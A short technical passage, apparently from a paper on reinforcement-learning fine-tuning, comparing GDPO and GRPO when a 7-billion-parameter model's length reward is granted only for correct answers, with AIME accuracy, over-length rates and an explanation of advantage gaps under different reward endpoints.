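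Changing the condition for the length reward worked better than changing its weight. When the 7-billion-parameter model earned the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO reached 57.7 per cent on AIME, above the untrained model's score, with 12.3 per cent of responses over the length limit. GRPO reached 53.3 per cent, with 29.2 per cent over the limit. With this condition, a long correct answer always scores above a wrong one, whichever endpoints the designer picks for the correctness reward. Under GRPO, the endpoints still affect the relative size of that gap. The difference in advantage between a long correct answer and a wrong one is half the difference between a short correct answer and a wrong one under +1/0, and two thirds of it under +1/−1.
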